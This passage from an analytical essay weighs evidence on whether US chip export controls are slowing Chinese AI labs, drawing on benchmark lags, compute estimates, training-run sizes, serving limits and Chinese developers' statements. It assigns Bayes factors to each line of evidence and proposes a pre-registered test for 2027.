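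Moonshot may also have given hacking ability a lower priority. It says it designed K3 for software engineering, office work, research and work with images (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). American companies may have deliberately trained their models for security work.

Results on demanding tasks that no filter blocks can help separate these explanations. K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, and V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did badly on CAISI's program-rewriting test, so neither filtering nor a lack of interest in hacking fully explains the gap. But the cause could still be something other than chips. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that American companies have more users doing serious work, whose failed jobs provide data for improving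 the next model. That advantage would be largest on long jobs, where a shortage of compute should also hurt performance.

Suppose K3's hacking scores have a probability of 0.8 if Chinese models match US models only on tasks that take little compute, and 0.4 if they have caught up generally, since filtering or specialization could also explain the scores. The scores then favor the first reading by a factor of 2. The longer lag on longer tasks might have a probability of 0.5 under the first reading, since the lag formula doesn't require it, and 0.2 under the second, which favors the first by a factor of 2.5.

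Like CAISI's mixed pattern, neither result is strong evidence about whether the controls work. For someone who thinks China would trail on demanding tasks even if the controls were failing, the odds that they work are multiplied by 1, so they don't change. The odds are multiplied by 1.3 or 1.4 for someone who thinks that, if the controls were failing, China would be equally likely to match the US on all tasks or only on less demanding ones.

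### How much compute China has

Counting chips can test whether restricted chips reach China freely, though it can't show how good Chinese models are. If the chips do get through freely, China should have plenty of compute. Scarce compute would be consistent with either working controls or engineering that makes up for the shortage.

| Estimate | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CSIS: AI chips, projected for the end of 2025** | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
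| **Epoch AI: share of the world's AI compute since 2022, as of October 2026** | 72% | About 10% | 7 |

The older estimate, from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, counts all chips equally, although American companies have faster ones, and leaves out smuggled and rented chips. It also includes 1.9 million H20s and B20s for 2024 and 2025, even though Washington restricted the H20 partway through that period. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead measures computing power, using customs records and including the chips China makes itself, so its ratio is a better guide to the computing power inside each country.

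Rented chips could change estimates of the compute available to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* counts 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a tenth of which is about two million. Its bounds for Chinese rentals would add anything from a third of that to four and a half times as much. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems, and CSIS expects China to conceal its strengths as well as its weaknesses.

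CSIS argues that whether China can give one lab enough chips matters more than national totals, and it thought China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips. By August 2026, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, more than four times its capacity a year earlier. That brought China closer to the 100,000 mark, but the United States had moved to a larger scale, and Horinger had only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

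The gap in computing power can be wider between individual companies than between the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in mid-2026, most of them newly delivered, according to minutes of an investor meeting with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhang describes the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had not confirmed that they were genuine.

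### The largest Chinese training runs

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the compute used in two recent Chinese training runs by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text, which is only an assumption, the run took a little over twice as much compute as LongCat's.

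American companies don't publish comparable figures. According to the minutes, Liang said that the largest models now use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time. Training such a model on the same amount of text would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly eight times as many as K3. That difference would be consistent with a severe shortage of compute in China, but Moonshot could also have chosen a smaller run because its design needed less compute.

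Chinese chips could handle a run of K3's size. Cunningham estimates that it would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run, however, may use a fifth or less of a development program's compute. A lab with slower chips can wait seven weeks for one run, but it can't easily wait ten times as long for every earlier experiment. The number of large experiments a lab can run would therefore be a better measure of how much the controls hurt than the size of its largest run.

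### Whether the controls caused the shortage

A shortage of compute is evidence for the controls only if they caused it. The best evidence that they did is that Chinese chipmakers lack high-bandwidth memory and good chipmaking equipment, both of which Washington restricts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a ratio that should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC, and linked the difference to SMIC's inferior equipment.

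ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarizes a Chinese press report that large Chinese technology companies are increasingly buying restricted Nvidia B300s directly instead of through intermediaries. They would have little reason to buy these chips if domestic ones met their needs, so this is further evidence against the claim that chips don't matter. The purchases also show that restricted chips are getting past the controls.

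Lack of money is the main rival explanation. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) contrasts Alibaba's three-year spending plan with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Tracking how much more a restricted chip costs in China than elsewhere would be one way to tell the two causes apart. A large premium would suggest that the controls are keeping buyers from getting chips, since buyers who lack only money wouldn't pay it.

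A large, legal delivery of chips would be a more direct test. CFR predicts that three million H200s would help Chinese labs close the gap with American models. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so that delivery would roughly double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. But by the lag formula, this doubling would shorten the national lag by only about two months, which might not be visible.

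A large American advantage in compute has a probability of about 0.9 if the controls are working and perhaps 0.6 if they are failing, because some accounts of failure also predict scarce compute in China. Observing that advantage therefore favors the controls working by a factor of 1.5. Evidence that restricted parts limit Chinese chip production gets a factor of 1.8, from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. That factor would be higher, but some critics doubt that compute determines how good models are.

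### Limits on serving users

Companies in China should be able to serve anyone who pays if chips are plentiful there, but should ration access, raise prices or delay releases if the controls have made chips scarce. In either case, followers might match only tasks that take little compute, so these observations are evidence only about the controls.

Rationing that continued for months after demand had become predictable would suggest a real chip shortage, but a short pause in new subscriptions means little. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions for Kimi K3 on July 19, three days after announcing the model. Liu and Zhang reported that requests over the previous 48 hours had come close to the company's capacity, and that it promised all available compute to existing subscribers. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, presents the pause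 as a sign of China's trouble getting AI chips. But any company that underestimates demand might have to do the same, because none can install thousands of chips in three days.

Prices are mixed evidence of a chip shortage. At launch, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026). A chip shortage at Moonshot could explain why K3 is expensive by Chinese standards. DeepSeek's low price would be hard to explain if it were also short of chips, unless competition keeps it from charging more. Liang told investors that Chinese prices were already low enough for a price war, according to a translated transcript in The Low Down.

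DeepSeek may have enough chips for its present customers. The company reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Cunningham thinks could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller version of V4. Estimated demand is 3 to 10 trillion. One Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in serving users but eight to ten in training. The larger gap in training weakens the case that the controls mainly limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models.

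Empty racks in data centers are even harder to interpret. In the district around Huawei's Horinger site, about 76 percent of server racks are occupied. A rack may be empty because its owner can't get chips, which would support the view that the controls work, or because nobody wants to rent it, which would count against that view. Reports of "unused capacity" are useful only if they distinguish empty racks from installed chips that aren't being used.

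Delays to flagship models since November would be better evidence if the rule on remote access had not coincided with the crackdown on distillation, which could also cause delays. For now, the limits on serving users should raise the odds that the controls are working by a factor of about 1.2.

### Score per unit of compute

If critics are right that efficiency makes up for chip scarcity, Chinese models should get better results from the same compute than American models released at the same time. If matching a result just takes less compute than reaching it first, Chinese models need only do better on this measure than older American models.

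Most published comparisons are of the second kind. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that a Chinese model and an earlier American one both solved every time.

| Chinese model | Cost per task | American model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The Chinese models were four to five months newer, and prices are only a rough guide to computing costs. The comparison also leaves out every task the Chinese model sometimes failed, so it measures efficiency only on work that followers have already mastered. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept level with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, but then stalled on a step it couldn't complete, however little each token cost.

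Claims about training efficiency have the same weakness. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believes that it trails American companies by 12 to 18 months but gets comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, a lab that reaches that result 12 to 18 months later needs between a tenth and a thirty-second as much. A twentieth is within that range, so DeepSeek's claim could be true even if it is no more efficient than an American lab would be today.

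According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of added compute as its predecessor, K2, but that comparison doesn't involve an American model. Fortune writes that LongCat matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from February, but Cunningham cites independent tests that put it close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

The designs of Chinese models show the influence of scarcity. Chan says developers have tried to use fewer parameters at a time and store numbers less precisely, largely out of necessity. Meituan reported that its chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory became the main bottleneck in training LongCat. Like the shift in Chinese research topics, these details show adaptation but not a net gain. Until American companies disclose the compute behind models of the same date, score per unit of compute gets a factor of about 1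 on both questions.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers should name chips as their main obstacle, especially in private, if the controls are holding their labs back, and complain more about other things if the controls are failing. Liang's remarks to investors support both views. According to the minutes, he traced every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals to computing resources. In the transcript, however, he says the gap in later-stage training is mainly in high-quality labeled data. The American companies started earlier, and he thinks the speed at which DeepSeek can catch up "isn't set by money or cards [chips]". He also complains that China spreads its resources over too many labs.

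Liang attributes even the shortage of computing resources to both the restrictions on buying chips and China's lower investment. DeepSeek had just raised about $7.4 billion, but he said that spending all of it on compute would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. In 2024 he had said that money was never the company's problem. His later remarks are therefore better evidence that DeepSeek lacks compute than that the controls caused the shortage.

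Exaggerating the chip shortage can help developers excuse a disappointing model or raise money from investors or the government. But developers also have reasons to play it down. Customers may avoid a supplier that is short of chips, Beijing wants Huawei's products to look good, and Washington would take an open complaint as evidence that its policy works. What developers say also depends on the audience. Liang's estimate of a 12-to-18-month lag, given to investors who might pay for more compute, is much longer than the three to six months in DeepSeek's own V4 paper, which was for customers.

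The remarks seem to have been intended for a small audience. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second fundraising round. The small intended audience makes the remarks somewhat more credible than a press release, though they were still part of a pitch to investors.

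How companies use their chips is harder to fake. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips to serve users and keep Nvidia's for training. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Companies wouldn't need to divide their chips this way if they could get as many of Nvidia's as they wanted.

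The statements and behavior together might have a probability of 0.8 if the controls are working and 0.6 if they are failing, which favors the first reading by a factor of about 1.3. Liang's admission of a long lag is better evidence that Chinese models have not caught up generally. A factor of about 2 seems reasonable for it, after allowing for his motives and for doubts about the minutes.

### A test fixed in advance

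A fair test, on terms both sides agreed to beforehand, would need to check whether Chinese models trail on demanding tasks and whether losing compute makes them trail.

To test the part about demanding tasks, an evaluator could write 200 short tasks and 200 long ones in subjects that safety filters don't block, such as rewriting software, analyzing data and solving research problems in math. The same people should write both sets, make sure they require equal expertise, and keep them private. They could deposit a digital fingerprint of the tasks by January 31, 2027, to prove later that they hadn't changed any.

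The evaluator would then test each leading American model released between February and June 2027 and record how long it took for a Chinese model to come within five points of its score. The result should be the average wait across all the American models, because major Chinese models come out months apart and any single wait would depend heavily on their release dates. If no Chinese model had come within five points of an American model by December 31, 2027, the wait would be counted up to that date.

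An average wait of under two months on both the short and the long tasks would mean that Chinese models had caught up generally. A wait of four months or more on the long tasks, and at least two months less on the short ones, would support the claim that Chinese models catch up on tasks that need little compute and trail on tasks that need a lot. A long wait on both sets would show that Chinese models were behind, but not that task length mattered. Any other result would leave the question open, and both sides should agree not to cite it as support.

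None of these results would show that the controls were responsible. To test that, the evaluator could compare Chinese labs using the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, which should hurt some of them much more than others. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips made up about 36 percent of China's compute. Under the lag formula with the newer values, losing all of them would lengthen the national lag by only about 1.4 months, too little to detect. But a lab that lost two thirds of its compute should fall more than three months further behind than one that lost none.

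Before seeing any scores, the evaluator would rank the main Chinese labs by the share of compute they had lost. If the labs with the largest losses fell at least three months further behind the others by the end of 2027, that would be evidence that the controls were working. A difference of less than one month would be evidence that they were failing. The evaluator would also need to record which labs had lost access to American models, because the crackdown on distillation could produce the same pattern.

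The test could easily miss a real effect because there are only a handful of labs and their lags already vary by many months. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of finding the three-month difference if the controls work and a 15 percent chance of finding one by accident if they don't. A positive result would then favor the controls working by a factor of 3.3, well above anything available now. A negative result would favor the controls failing by a factor of only 1.7.

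Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, and Nvidia, which wants looser ones, would both have to accept the result. If both agreed to the test in advance, neither could easily dismiss it. The Commerce Department would have to take part too, since it will see licence applications for large rentals. Each should state in writing what result would change its position. UK AISI would be a more neutral evaluator than CAISI, but Chinese labs might still distrust an institute from an American ally. An institute from a country outside the dispute could hold a copy of the tasks and watch the tests. The evaluator could test most Chinese models without their developers' consent, because anyone can download them, but reliable figures for each lab's compute would be much harder to get.

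The table compares the failure reading with the version of the cheap-match reading in which the controls work. Several rows depend on the same tests or the same investor meeting, so multiplying all the factors would overstate the evidence.

| Observation | Expected if the controls are failing and China has caught up | Expected if followers match only cheap tasks and the controls work | Found by late 2026 | Factor for trailing on expensive tasks | Factor for the controls working |
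|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3's hacking scores** | Small gap | Wide gap | 32% against 76%, and step 17 against 28.5 | 2 | 1 to 1.3 |
| **Lag on short and long tasks** | Little lag on either | A lag, possibly longer on long tasks | 4 to 5 months on short tasks, about 7 or more on long ones | 2.5 | 1 to 1.4 |
| **National compute** | Plentiful if chips get through, scarce if efficiency makes up for them | Scarce | About a seventh of the American total, not counting rented chips | 1 | 1.5 |
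| **Cause of the shortage** | Mostly money, or no serious shortage | Restricted memory and equipment | Both restricted parts and money | 1 | 1.8 |
| **Limits on serving users** | Few and brief | Lasting quotas, high prices and delays | A pause for K3, but low prices at DeepSeek | 1 | 1.2 |
| **Score per unit of compute** | Better than American models of the same date | Better only than older American models | Cheaper than older models, with no good comparison for the same date | 1 | 1 |
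| **Developers' statements and use of chips** | Chips are a minor obstacle | Chips are the main obstacle | Liang blames compute, money and data, and labs save Nvidia chips for training | 2 | 1.3 |
| **Labs that lose the most compute in 2027** | No extra lag | At least three months of extra lag | Not yet known | 1 | 3.3 if they fall behind, 0.6 if they don't |
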